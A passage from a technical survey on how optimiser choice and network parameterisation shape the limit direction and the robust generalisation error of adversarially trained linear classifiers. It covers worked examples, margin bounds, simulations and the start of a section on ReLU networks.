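The short proof for clean steepest descent needs one new ingredient, a lower bound on the gradient. Write $\gamma$ for $\gamma_{r,q}(c)$, and let $u$ be a vector of $\ell_r$ norm 1 that attains it. Every perturbed example has a score of at least $\gamma$ under $u$, so any subgradient $g$ of the worst-case loss at $w$ satisfies

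$$\|g\|_{r^*}\ \ge\ -g \cdot u\ \ge\ \gamma\,L_c(w).$$

Earlier versions of this inequality covered either gradient descent or the unperturbed loss, but none changed both the optimiser and the loss. In continuous time, the inequality implies that the loss falls at a rate of at least $\gamma^2 L_c^2$, so it is at most $1/(\gamma^2 t)$ at time $t$. The rest of the proof for the unperturbed loss carries over, with worst-case scores in place of clean ones.

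The argument does not depend on the specific form of the $\ell_r$ norm. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) uses a similar inequality for clean training with several classes, in which the margin multiplies a quantity that tracks the loss. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) studies clean training by steepest descent in Schatten norms, which are $\ell_p$ norms of a weight matrix's singular values.

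Tsilivis and colleagues work in continuous time to avoid technical difficulties at the kinks of the loss, which they state do not affect the asymptotic behaviour. These difficulties can affect it for coordinate descent with finite steps. Suppose both signed examples are $(2, 1)$, the adversary uses $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $c = 1.6$, and training starts from zero, with the usual software convention that the sign of a zero weight is zero. The first step raises the first weight. From then on, the worst perturbation reduces the first feature to 0.4. The second feature becomes $-0.6$ if the second weight is positive, becomes 2.6 if it is negative, and stays at 1 if it is zero. The partial derivative with respect to the second weight is larger in magnitude in all three cases, so coordinate descent keeps changing that weight and never returns to the first. The loss does not go to zero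 at any constant step size, although the data are robustly separable up to $c = 2$.

In continuous time, the second weight can stay exactly at zero while the first grows. A finite-step version can do the same when started at zero if it uses the minimum-norm subgradient of the whole loss, whose second coordinate is zero there. Gradient descent cannot get stuck this way because it changes all the weights at every step. Feng and Paudice's theorem covers gradient descent at any constant step size.

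Less is known about how fast the other optimisers converge. For clean steepest descent with steps proportional to 1/loss, Wang and colleagues improve the bound on the margin shortfall from order $(\log n + \log T)/\sqrt{T}$ to order $\log n/T$. This improvement requires a strongly convex norm, which excludes coordinate and sign descent. Their fast rates for adversarial training cover only gradient descent and its accelerated version.

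### One example under three optimisers

With a single signed example $z$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, we can write down the limit for every optimiser. The same chain of inequalities as for gradient descent, with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

$$w_j\ \propto\ \mathrm{sign}(z_j)\,(|z_j| - c)_+^{1/(r-1)}$$

for $1 < r < \infty$. The perturbations shrink each feature by $c$, and the optimiser decides how strongly to favour the largest of the shrunken features. At $r = 2$ the weights are proportional to them. As $r$ falls towards 1 the exponent grows and the largest feature takes all the weight, as in coordinate descent. As $r$ goes to infinity the exponent goes to zero, and every feature larger than $c$ gets the same weight, as in sign descent.

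For the example $(2, 1)$ the three main optimisers select these directions:

| Radius $c$ | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Their $\ell_\infty$ margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 2, 1.67, 1.5 |
| 0.5 | $(1, 0)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 2, 1.75, 1.5 |
| 0.9 | $(1, 0)$ | $(11, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 2, 1.92, 1.5 |
| 1.1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 2, 2, 2 |

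Gradient descent turns gradually as the radius grows. Sign descent ignores the perturbations until $c$ reaches 1 and then drops the second feature all at once. (At $c = 1$ exactly, any second weight between zero and the first weight gives the same robust margin.)

The differences are much larger for the example with one feature equal to 2 and 10,000 features equal to 0.01. At $c = 0.005$, coordinate descent selects a classifier with an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 2, gradient descent selects one with a margin of about 0.086, and sign descent selects one with a margin of about 0.010. At any radius above 0.01, the three classifiers are identical.

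### Matching the optimiser to the perturbations

Coordinate descent selects $(1, 0)$ in every row of the table because its step norm, $\ell_1$, is dual to the perturbation norm, $\ell_\infty$. When $r = p$, every candidate direction has $\|w\|_p = 1$, so

$$\gamma_{p,q}(c) = \max_{\|w\|_p = 1}\ \min_i\ w \cdot z_i - c = \gamma_q - c.$$

The adversary lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, as it does with gradient descent and $\ell_2$ perturbations. The best direction is therefore the one with the largest $\ell_q$ margin, both in clean training and at every radius below $\gamma_q$. Sign descent with $\ell_1$ perturbations is another matched pair.

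An optimiser with a matched norm removes the need to choose the radius well. Coordinate descent in continuous time gives the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin for any radius below $\gamma_\infty$, whereas gradient descent needs a large enough radius. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore argue that gradient descent may be a poor choice for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, although a larger margin on the training points does not guarantee fewer errors on new data.

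### Agreement near the threshold

The choice of optimiser matters less as the radius $c$ approaches $\gamma_q$. The selected classifier's $\ell_q$ margin lies between $c$ and $\gamma_q$ for any step norm. At $c = 0.95\,\gamma_q$, every optimiser selects a classifier whose $\ell_q$ margin is within 5% of the largest possible. If only one direction attains $\gamma_q$, the selected classifiers all converge to that direction as $c$ approaches $\gamma_q$.

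Tsilivis and colleagues state that all the max-margin separators are the same at the largest separable radius, $c = \gamma_q$. At this radius, the smallest worst-case score is zero for the directions with the largest $\ell_q$ margin and negative for all others. Dividing by $\|w\|_r$ does not change which scores are zero, so the set of best directions is the same for every $r$. But the set can contain more than one direction, and then optimisers can disagree at every radius below $\gamma_q$. Take the signed examples $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(3, 0, -2)$ with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, for which $\gamma_\infty = 1$. At every radius below 1, gradient descent selects $(9, 6, 4)$ and sign descent selects $(3, 3, 1)$. Both have an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 1, so they are equally robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of the training points.

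The agreement is also a limit as $c$ approaches $\gamma_q$ from below. At $c = \gamma_q$, the worst-case loss cannot go to zero, so the convergence argument does not apply, even though the definition of separability in Theorem 4.3 includes this case.

### When clean training is already the most robust

If the step norm is dual to the perturbation norm, adversarial and clean training have the same limit, so the adversary is unnecessary. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines a maximally robust classifier as one that still classifies every training point correctly under the largest possible perturbation. A linear classifier is maximally robust exactly when it has the largest margin in the perturbation norm. By the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues, clean steepest descent with the dual step norm reaches that margin.

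Explicit regularisation can also select the margin. If we add $\lambda\|w\|_p$ to the clean loss and let $\lambda$ shrink to zero, the minimisers converge in direction to a classifier with the largest $\ell_q$ margin. The penalty, rather than the optimiser, then determines which margin is maximised, so any algorithm that solves the regularised problem will work.

Faghri and colleagues tested both routes on synthetic separable data with more features than examples, averaging over three random seeds. For each of the three perturbation norms, the matching optimiser and the matching penalty found a maximally robust classifier, while the other methods found less robust ones. The gap widened with the number of features per example. This matches the theory and suggests that the choice of optimiser matters most in heavily overparameterised models.

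They also argue that adversarial training is at a disadvantage because it needs the right radius. In their linear experiments, it found the maximally robust classifier only when they trained it at the largest radius that any classifier could tolerate. But for the example $(2, 1)$, gradient descent already reaches the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin at half the threshold, so this is not a general rule. Their objection is stronger at the threshold itself, where the loss stays positive. The average loss may then be lower for a classifier that gets one perturbed point wrong and is very confident about the rest than for one that gets every point right by a small amount.

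Clean training has its own disadvantages. The result requires separable data and concerns only the training points. With a constant step size, clean training approaches its limit very slowly. One also has to know the perturbation norm in advance, because an optimiser matched to one norm can do badly against perturbations in another. For example, sign descent does badly against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations when there are many tiny features.

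Faghri and colleagues found that their linear results held only partly for deep networks on CIFAR-10. When they trained networks with TRADES, which adds a robustness penalty to the clean loss, robustness fell as they reduced the penalty, whereas in the linear experiments a small enough penalty was best. They suggest that larger networks and longer training might remove the difference, but did not test this.

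### Diagonal linear networks

Changing how we write the classifier can have a similar effect to changing the optimiser. A diagonal linear network with parameter vectors $a$ and $b$ computes

$$f(x) = w \cdot x, \qquad w_j = a_j^2 - b_j^2.$$

It can represent every linear classifier and nothing else, but gradient descent now takes Euclidean steps in $a$ and $b$ instead of $w$.

For any parameters,

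$$|w_j| = |a_j^2 - b_j^2|\ \le\ a_j^2 + b_j^2,$$

with equality when $a_j$ or $b_j$ is zero. The cheapest way to produce a positive weight $w_j$ is therefore $a_j = \sqrt{w_j}$ and $b_j = 0$, and for a negative weight the roles are reversed. Adding over the features, the smallest value of $\|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2$ that produces a given $w$ is exactly $\|w\|_1$. Keeping the parameters short in the Euclidean norm thus keeps the classifier short in the $\ell_1$ norm.

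Tsilivis and colleagues combine this with a theorem on adversarial training of homogeneous networks. If the worst-case loss goes to zero, gradient descent with vanishing steps converges in direction to a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_{a,\,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot z_i - c\|w\|_p \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

By the algebra above, the global minimum of this problem gives the classifier with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm that meets the constraints. The paper states that the two problems have the same optimal value, but the value here is half the $\ell_1$ norm. The factor of one half does not affect the minimisers. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, this classifier is also the limit of coordinate descent and has the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin at any radius.

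The update equations show how gradient descent comes to favour few features. In continuous time,

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = -4\,(a_j^2 + b_j^2)\,\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial w_j}.$$

A weight with large parameters moves faster than one with small parameters, so early differences between features compound. For the example $(2, 1)$ with all the parameters starting at $\alpha$, clean training gives

$$w_1 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(8\tau), \qquad w_2 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(4\tau),$$

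where $\tau$ is the accumulated loss. For large $\tau$ the second weight is about $\alpha\sqrt{w_1}$, so the direction converges to $(1, 0)$, while gradient descent on $w$ itself would stay at $(2, 1)$. By the time the first weight has reached 10, the second is about 2.9 if $\alpha = 1$ and 0.32 if $\alpha = 0.1$. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.5 the corresponding values are 1.7 and 0.10. The radius does not change the limit, but it brings the direction closer to it at the same weight length, and so does starting from smaller parameters.

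Convergence to a KKT point does not guarantee the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, because the problem in $a$ and $b$ is not convex. If $a_1$ and $b_1$ both start at zero in this example, their gradients are zero, so they never change. For $c$ below 1, the second weight can still drive the worst-case loss to zero, so the theorem applies and the direction converges to $(0, 1)$. This is a KKT point, but its $\ell_\infty$ margin is 1, half the largest possible. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that extending techniques for diagonal networks trained on clean data can prove convergence to the global minimum. Any such proof has to rule out starting points like this one.

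Deeper diagonal networks favour even sparser classifiers. If each weight is a product of $k$ parameters, the smallest sum of their squares is $k|w_j|^{2/k}$, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. For clean training, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a corresponding bias towards a large margin relative to the $\ell_{2/k}$ quasi-norm of the weights. This is the $\ell_1$ norm at $k = 2$, but for $k > 2$ it is not a norm, and the optimisation problem is not convex even in terms of $w$.

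### Convolutional linear networks

A linear convolutional network behaves like a diagonal one after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Convolution slides the same filter across the input, and if the filter wraps around at the edges, convolution multiplies each frequency's coefficient separately. In a two-layer linear network of this kind, each Fourier coefficient of the classifier is therefore the product of one coefficient from each layer, up to constants and complex conjugates. Keeping the parameters small keeps the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients small.

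Faghri and colleagues conclude that clean gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network finds the classifier most robust to perturbations whose amplitude is bounded at every frequency. The theorem holds for almost all separable data sets and assumes that the iterates converge suitably. For more than two layers, it guarantees only a first-order stationary point. On synthetic data, the two-layer network slowly approached the largest tolerable perturbation. Explicitly penalising the Fourier coefficients gave about the same robustness as a convex solver.

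This robustness protects against one kind of adversary, which can disturb all frequencies at once but each only slightly. Faghri and colleagues built such an attack and tested it on deep CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public ranking of defences, most of them trained to resist $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. With a frequency limit of 20/255, which kept the visible changes small, accuracy fell almost to zero for all of them. The linear theorem does not apply to these networks, but the experiment shows that a classifier can be robust in one norm and still vulnerable in another.

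### Deep fully connected linear networks

A fully connected linear network multiplies the input by several unrestricted weight matrices, $f(x) = W_k \cdots W_1 x$, so the classifier $w$ is their product. Li and colleagues suggested these networks as a next step for the theory of adversarial training. Lv and Zhu (2022) prove in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that for linearly separable data the direction of $w$ converges to the max-margin direction of the original data set.

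This seems to conflict with the single-layer results, where perturbations usually turn the classifier away from the clean direction. The paper's abstract states the theorem without specifying a perturbation norm or a step size. Step size cannot explain the difference, even though Feng and Paudice list the paper among analyses that require step sizes exponentially small in the dimension, because gradient descent on a single layer with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations converges to $u_{2,\infty}(c)$ at any constant step size.

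The perturbation norm can explain the discrepancy between the theorem and the single-layer result. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, the robust max-margin direction is the ordinary $\ell_2$ max-margin direction at every radius below $\gamma_2$, so the two results agree. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the theorem cannot hold in general, since a single-layer network is already a counterexample.

Adding layers does not remove the conflict. The same paper proves that adversarial training of homogeneous networks, with $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and vanishing steps, leads to a KKT point of a margin problem on the adversarial examples. For a deep linear network, this problem minimises the sum of the squared entries of all the matrices, subject to worst-case scores of at least 1. Let $h$ be the column vector $(W_k \cdots W_2)^\top$, so that $w = W_1^\top h$. The first-order condition for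 the first matrix is

$$W_1 = h\,v^\top, \qquad v = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(z_i - c\,g),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative multipliers, zero for examples whose worst-case score exceeds 1, and $g$ is a subgradient of $\|w\|_p$. Substituting this into $w = W_1^\top h$ gives

$$w = \|h\|_2^2 \sum_i \lambda_i\,(z_i - c\,g).$$

These are the KKT conditions of the robust support vector machine, with multipliers $\|h\|_2^2\lambda_i$. That problem is convex and has a unique solution, so every KKT point of the deep problem gives a classifier in the direction $u_{2,q}(c)$. Depth therefore does not change the limit direction as long as the conditions of the homogeneous-network theorem hold. For the examples at $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $1/8$, the product of the matrices should converge in direction to $(3, 1)$, as in a single layer, rather than to the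 clean direction $(2, 1)$.

The condition also implies that the first matrix approaches rank one, meaning that its rows become multiples of the same vector. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* reports the same tendency for all but the last layer in clean training. In a diagonal network, by contrast, the parameters of one feature cannot contribute to another feature's weight, and this restriction replaces the Euclidean norm with the $\ell_1$ norm.

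## What the selected margin does to error on new data

In the limit, adversarial training makes a linear classifier robust on its training points, but it may still fail on perturbed versions of inputs it has not seen. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) note in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that an adversarially trained deep network can reach about 96% accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on perturbed test images. Linear classifiers can also have large gaps, depending on which robust separator the algorithm selects.

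### Robust error

The robust error of a classifier is the probability that an adversary with radius $c$ can make it misclassify a new example. It is the sum of the clean error and the boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier gets an example right but the example lies within $c$ of the decision boundary.

For the simplest random data, both parts depend on just two properties of the weights. Suppose the features are independent standard Gaussians and the label is the sign of $w^* \cdot x$ for some target vector $w^*$. The clean error is then the angle between $w$ and $w^*$ divided by $\pi$. The adversary can defeat the classifier on every input whose score is at most $c\|w\|_p$ in absolute value. Since the score divided by $\|w\|_2$ is a standard Gaussian $Z$, the fraction of such inputs is

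$$P\left(|Z| \le c\,\frac{\|w\|_p}{\|w\|_2}\right).$$

For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and $\sqrt{d}$ if all weights have the same size. For 512 weights drawn from a Gaussian, it is about 18. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can then change the prediction on 63% of inputs, even if $w$ points exactly along the target. With a single non-zero weight, it can do so on 4%.

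For $\ell_2$ perturbations, the ratio is always 1. Training with them also leaves the limit direction unchanged, so in the limit it does not change the error on new data.

The choice of separator matters most when examples are scarce. VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, and Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that perturbations do not increase it for linear classifiers. When there are many more examples than features, every linear classifier that is robust on the training points is therefore nearly as robust on new points from the same distribution.

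### A margin bound for perturbed inputs

When features outnumber examples, a useful guarantee has to depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, consider all weight vectors with $\|w\|_r \le W$. They measure training performance with the ramp loss, which is 1 when the worst-case score is zero or less, 0 when it is at least $\rho$, and linear in between. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every such classifier satisfies

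$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \text{average ramp loss} + \frac{2}{\rho}\,R_c + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R_c$ is the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case scores, which measures how well they can match random signs $\sigma_i = \pm 1$:

$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\ \max_{\|w\|_r \le W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\big(w \cdot z_i - c\|w\|_p\big).$$

The adversary subtracts the same amount from every score, so the perturbations contribute $-c\|w\|_p$ times the average of the signs. That average has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the contribution is positive only when the average is negative, which happens about half the time. Hence

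$$R_c\ \le\ R_0 + \frac{cW}{2\sqrt{n}}\,\max\big(d^{\,1/p - 1/r},\ 1\big).$$

The last factor is the largest $\ell_p$ norm that a vector of $\ell_r$ norm 1 can have. It equals 1 whenever $r \le p$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, $p$ is 1, so the factor is 1 if we control the $\ell_1$ norm and $\sqrt{d}$ if we control the $\ell_2$ norm. With 512 features, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 23.

Yin and colleagues proved the $\ell_\infty$ case, and Awasthi and colleagues extended it to all $\ell_q$ perturbations. Both papers give matching lower bounds on $R_c$, so a better proof cannot remove the dimension from the complexity. But $R_c$ describes the whole class of classifiers, and the classifier that training selects may do much better than the bound.

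These results suggest keeping the $\ell_1$ norm small when the perturbations are $\ell_\infty$. But the bound also depends on the norm limit $W$, and a good classifier can satisfy a much smaller limit on its $\ell_2$ norm than on its $\ell_1$ norm.

### Sparse and dense targets

Tsilivis and colleagues compare the two norms by assuming that some target $w^*$ labels every perturbed input correctly. Their proof needs slightly more, namely that $w^*$ gives every perturbed input a score of at least 1. The robust max-margin solution for step norm $\ell_r$, scaled so that its smallest worst-case score is 1, is then no longer than $w^*$ in that norm. We can set $W = \|w^*\|_r$ and $\rho = 1$, which makes the ramp loss zero. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, apart from the term with $\delta$, the robust error is at most

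$$\frac{\|w^*\|_1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(2\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\log(2d)} + c\Big) \quad \text{for } r = 1,$$

$$\frac{\|w^*\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(2\max_i\|x_i\|_2 + c\sqrt{d}\Big) \quad \text{for } r = 2.$$

(The constants printed in the paper differ between its main text and its appendix. The ones here follow from the bound on $R_c$.)

Which bound is smaller depends on how many entries of the target and the inputs are non-zero. Suppose that the non-zero entries have size around 1, and that a sparse vector has $k$ of them. Without constants and the common factor $1/\sqrt{n}$, the bounds are:

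| Target | Inputs | Bound with $\ell_1$ control | Bound with $\ell_2$ control |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | $d\sqrt{\log d} + cd$ | $d + cd$ |
| sparse | dense | $k\sqrt{\log d} + ck$ | $\sqrt{kd} + c\sqrt{kd}$ |
| dense | sparse | $d\sqrt{\log d} + cd$ | $\sqrt{kd} + cd$ |
| sparse | sparse | $k\sqrt{\log d} + ck$ | $k + c\sqrt{kd}$ |

If the target and inputs are both dense, controlling the $\ell_2$ norm has a logarithmic advantage over controlling the $\ell_1$ norm in clean training, but this advantage matters less as the perturbation radius grows. If the target is sparse and the inputs are dense, controlling the $\ell_1$ norm is better at every radius, and the perturbations increase its advantage.

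The perturbations make the most difference when both are sparse. The two bounds are then similar at $c = 0$, but the bound under $\ell_2$ control grows much faster with the radius $c$. With $d = 512$ and $k = 4$, the coefficient of $c$ is 45 under $\ell_2$ control and 4 under $\ell_1$ control.

With a dense target and sparse inputs, $\ell_2$ control is better even though the perturbations are $\ell_\infty$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ still applies, but the target's $\ell_2$ norm is smaller than its $\ell_1$ norm by about the same factor, so the perturbation terms are about equal. These terms are also small, because such a target is robust only to very small perturbations. Its scores are at most about $k$, and the adversary can lower them by about $cd$, so the radius $c$ can be at most about $k/d$, or 0.008 in the example. The perturbation term is negligible at such radii, so $\ell_2$ control keeps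 the advantage it has in clean training.

These bounds are loose. For a dense target with dense inputs and 1,024 examples, $d/\sqrt{n}$ is 16, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the target's scores are much larger than 1, we can scale the target down, which tightens both bounds by the same factor. The table is therefore more useful for choosing a norm than for predicting the error.

### Simulations with 512 features

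Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions by training linear models with gradient descent and coordinate descent, and diagonal linear networks with gradient descent. Coordinate descent and the diagonal networks favour a small $\ell_1$ norm. The data had 512 features, and the training sets ranged from 64 to 1,024 examples. For each training set, they estimated the largest separable radius $\gamma_\infty$ by running coordinate descent on unperturbed data for 100,000 steps. They then trained with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations whose radius was a fraction of $\gamma_\infty$, a quarter in their main comparisons, and measured robust accuracy at that same perturbation radius on about 262,000 new points.

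With a dense target and dense Gaussian inputs, the three methods had almost the same test accuracy after clean training, but after adversarial training on few examples, gradient descent's robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below that of the other two. When the target had about 4 non-zero weights and the inputs were dense, gradient descent was already behind after clean training, and adversarial training widened the gap. With a dense target and sparse inputs, gradient descent could still do better than coordinate descent at positive radii, as the bounds predict.

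Coordinate descent's advantage, averaged over training-set sizes, grew as the radius rose from zero to a quarter of $\gamma_\infty$. At large radii the methods performed similarly, as expected near the threshold.

The gap for dense targets and inputs is much larger than the bounds suggest, but the formula for Gaussian inputs can explain it. With 64 examples, the classifier with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin has at most 64 non-zero weights, because it solves a linear programme with 64 constraints. Its ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ is therefore at most 8. Clean gradient descent spreads its weights over all 512 features and has a ratio of about 18. Adversarial training at a small radius lowers the ratio only part of the way. At $c = 0.05$, roughly a quarter of the threshold for 64 examples, an attack can change the predicted label of 63% of inputs if the ratio is 18, and of at most 31% if it is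 8. The ratio has no effect on clean accuracy, so the methods can perform similarly on clean data even when their error under attack differs.

Lower robust error did not always come with lower clean error. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained on dense targets and inputs at half the threshold, coordinate descent had lower robust error than gradient descent but higher clean error.

The simulations do not match the theory exactly. Gaussian inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the target's boundary, so no target labels every perturbed input correctly, as the bounds require. The threshold falls as the training set grows, so the adversary is weaker for larger training sets. Training stopped at a loss of 0.001, when the direction may still have been far from its limit. On sparse inputs with 1,024 examples, some runs did not quite reach full robust accuracy even on the training set. For the case where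 both the target and the inputs are sparse, the paper's appendix describes the inputs as dense Gaussians, so it is unclear how that data set was made. Coordinate descent was hard to run at large radii, consistent with the earlier example in which it gets stuck on one weight.

### Exact errors in high dimensions

In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculate the error, rather than bound it, for adversarial training with an explicit penalty on the weights. They let the numbers of examples and features go to infinity at a fixed ratio, and assume independent standard Gaussian features, labels from a linear target with or without noise, and target weights drawn independently of each other. The clean and robust errors then converge to fixed values that depend on three averages over the weights. One can find these averages, and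 so the errors, by solving a small system of equations, without training a classifier.

Evaluating the formulas for different penalties showed that penalising the dual norm of the perturbation significantly improved both robustness and accuracy. With scarce data, the choice of norm mattered more as the perturbations grew. These results support the advice from the margin bounds with actual errors instead of upper limits, though only for Gaussian data. They apply to an optimiser's implicit bias to the extent that the optimiser reaches the same solution as a vanishing penalty.

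Such a limit is informative only if the radius $c$ shrinks as the dimension grows. With dense weights, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary shifts the normalised score by about $c\sqrt{d}$, so $c$ must be of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies clean and adversarial training in this limit for attacks that do not change an input's true label. It finds that the radius must scale with the dimension at one particular rate, because at any other rate the attacks become either too weak to matter or strong enough to flip any label.

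### Stopping before the limit

A classifier that does not maximise any margin on the training set can be better than the max-margin solutions for all the norms compared so far. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* for adversarially trained logistic regression with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. They add a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the worst-case loss. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution converges in direction to $u_{2,\infty}(c)$, the limit of gradient descent.

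Their inputs are standard Gaussians, and the label is the sign of the first feature, with no noise. They test only with perturbations that leave the first feature unchanged, so the true classifier has no robust error. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and a radius of 0.1, they reduced $\lambda$ well below the value at which the classifier became robust on every training example. Its clean and robust errors on new data rose substantially. Running gradient descent without a penalty had the same effect, and stopping it early gave lower errors than training to convergence.

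One possible reason is that the training perturbations push about 8% of the examples across the true boundary, which acts like label noise. Donhauser and colleagues also trained with perturbations that leave the first feature unchanged, and the penalty still helped, so this effect is not the full explanation.

A strong penalty seems to select sparser weights. When the weights are small, the logistic loss is almost linear in the scores, so training maximises the average worst-case score instead of the smallest one. The solution then has the same direction as it would for a single signed example at $\bar z$, the average of all the signed examples. That direction is $\bar z$ with each coordinate shrunk towards zero by $c$.

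In the simulation, the first coordinate of $\bar z$ is about 0.80, and the others vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Subtracting 0.1 from each coordinate's magnitude, stopping at zero, removes all but about a dozen of the 7,999 uninformative features and leaves a classifier within about 4 degrees of the true one. Gradient descent from zero with small steps starts in this direction, which explains why early stopping can work as well as a penalty.

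The max-margin solution has to fit every training point. About 80 of the 1,000 examples have a first feature smaller than 0.1 in absolute value, and the true classifier is not robust on them. A classifier that is robust on all of them must use features that carry no information about new labels.

When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough training labels to make the data inseparable, the unpenalised classifier trained on those labels had a lower robust error than the max-margin solution for the correct labels. They do not recommend flipping labels, because a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better.

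Their theorem gives the exact limits of the clean and robust errors as the numbers of examples and features grow at a fixed ratio, with $c$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. These limits depend on an optimisation problem that they solved numerically, so they showed the penalty's advantage by computation but did not prove it in general. For early stopping they have only simulations. A proof would have to track the weights during training. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) does this for stochastic gradient descent, though with $\ell_2$ perturbations.

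Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in linear regression with squared loss, noiseless labels and no adversary during training. Clean error is lowest as the ridge penalty goes to zero. Under $\ell_2$ perturbations, errors orthogonal to the target raise the overall error more, so a positive penalty gives a lower error. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) studies the same question for more flexible regression methods, some of which can fit noisy data exactly and still reach the best possible rates for clean error.

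### When adversarial training raises robust error

With few training examples, adversarial training can give a higher robust error than clean training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) for an adversary that attacks only the informative feature. In their data, the first feature is $s$ for positive examples and $-s$ for negative ones, and the other $d - 1$ features are Gaussian noise. The adversary can change the first feature by up to $c < s$, so a classifier that uses only this feature is always right.

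The max-margin solution also uses the noise. Let $m$ be the largest $\ell_2$ margin that a classifier can achieve on the training set with the noise features alone, and $v$ the unit vector that attains it. When there are fewer examples than noise features, $m$ is positive and typically about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The perturbation reduces the first feature from $s$ to $s - c$, so the robust max-margin direction is

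$$w\ \propto\ (s - c,\ m\,v).$$

A larger training radius therefore reduces the weight on the only useful feature. On a new example the noise is unrelated to $v$. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the robust error at a test radius $c'$ is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(s - c)(s - c')}{m}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This rises with $c$ at every test radius below $s$. With 50 examples, 1,000 features and $s = 6$, as in one of their experiments, $m$ is about 4.4. At a test radius of 4.5, the formula gives a robust error of about 2% after clean training and 30% after adversarial training at the same radius.

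The harm disappears once the number of examples is well above twice the number of noise features, because the noise then almost certainly cannot separate the training set. The max-margin solution then uses only the first feature, whatever the training radius. Clarysse and colleagues report a similar dependence on sample size for image networks attacked with masks, blur and changes in lighting.

The theorem also holds for small $\ell_1$ perturbations, because an $\ell_1$ adversary uses its whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. It does not hold for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which also penalize weight on the noise features. On the same data, once the radius $c$ exceeds the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin that the noise features allow on their own, any weight on them lowers the smallest worst-case score. With 50 examples and 1,000 features, that margin is typically below 0.5, in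 which case adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations at any radius from 0.5 up to 6 selects the true classifier exactly.

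## Nonlinear networks: what has been proved

The theory is much weaker for nonlinear networks than for linear classifiers. If adversarial training by gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishing steps) reaches a small enough loss on the perturbed training points, the direction of the network's parameters approaches a KKT point of a margin problem on those points. A KKT point need not have the largest margin. The margin is also relative to the length of the parameter vector, so it does not directly measure an input's distance from the decision boundary.

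### What changes beyond linear models

A simple nonlinear network has one hidden layer of ReLU units,

$$f(\theta; x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x),$$

where $\theta$ collects all the $a_j$ and $w_j$. A unit is active on an input if $w_j \cdot x$ is positive. The prediction is the sign of $f$, and the score of an example is $y f(\theta; x)$.

The worst perturbation no longer has a closed form. The network is linear in $x$ as long as the same units stay active, but a perturbation can cross into a region with a different slope. Take

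$$f(x) = 5|x_1| - \max(0, x_2),$$

which needs three units because $|x_1| = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, -x_1)$. A positive example at $(1, 1)$ has a score of 4. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 2, FGSM follows the slope at $(1, 1)$ and jumps to $(-1, 3)$, where the score is 2. The worst point is $(0, 3)$, where the score is $-3$. PGD with steps of 0.5 reaches it in four steps, but on larger networks PGD has no such guarantee either.

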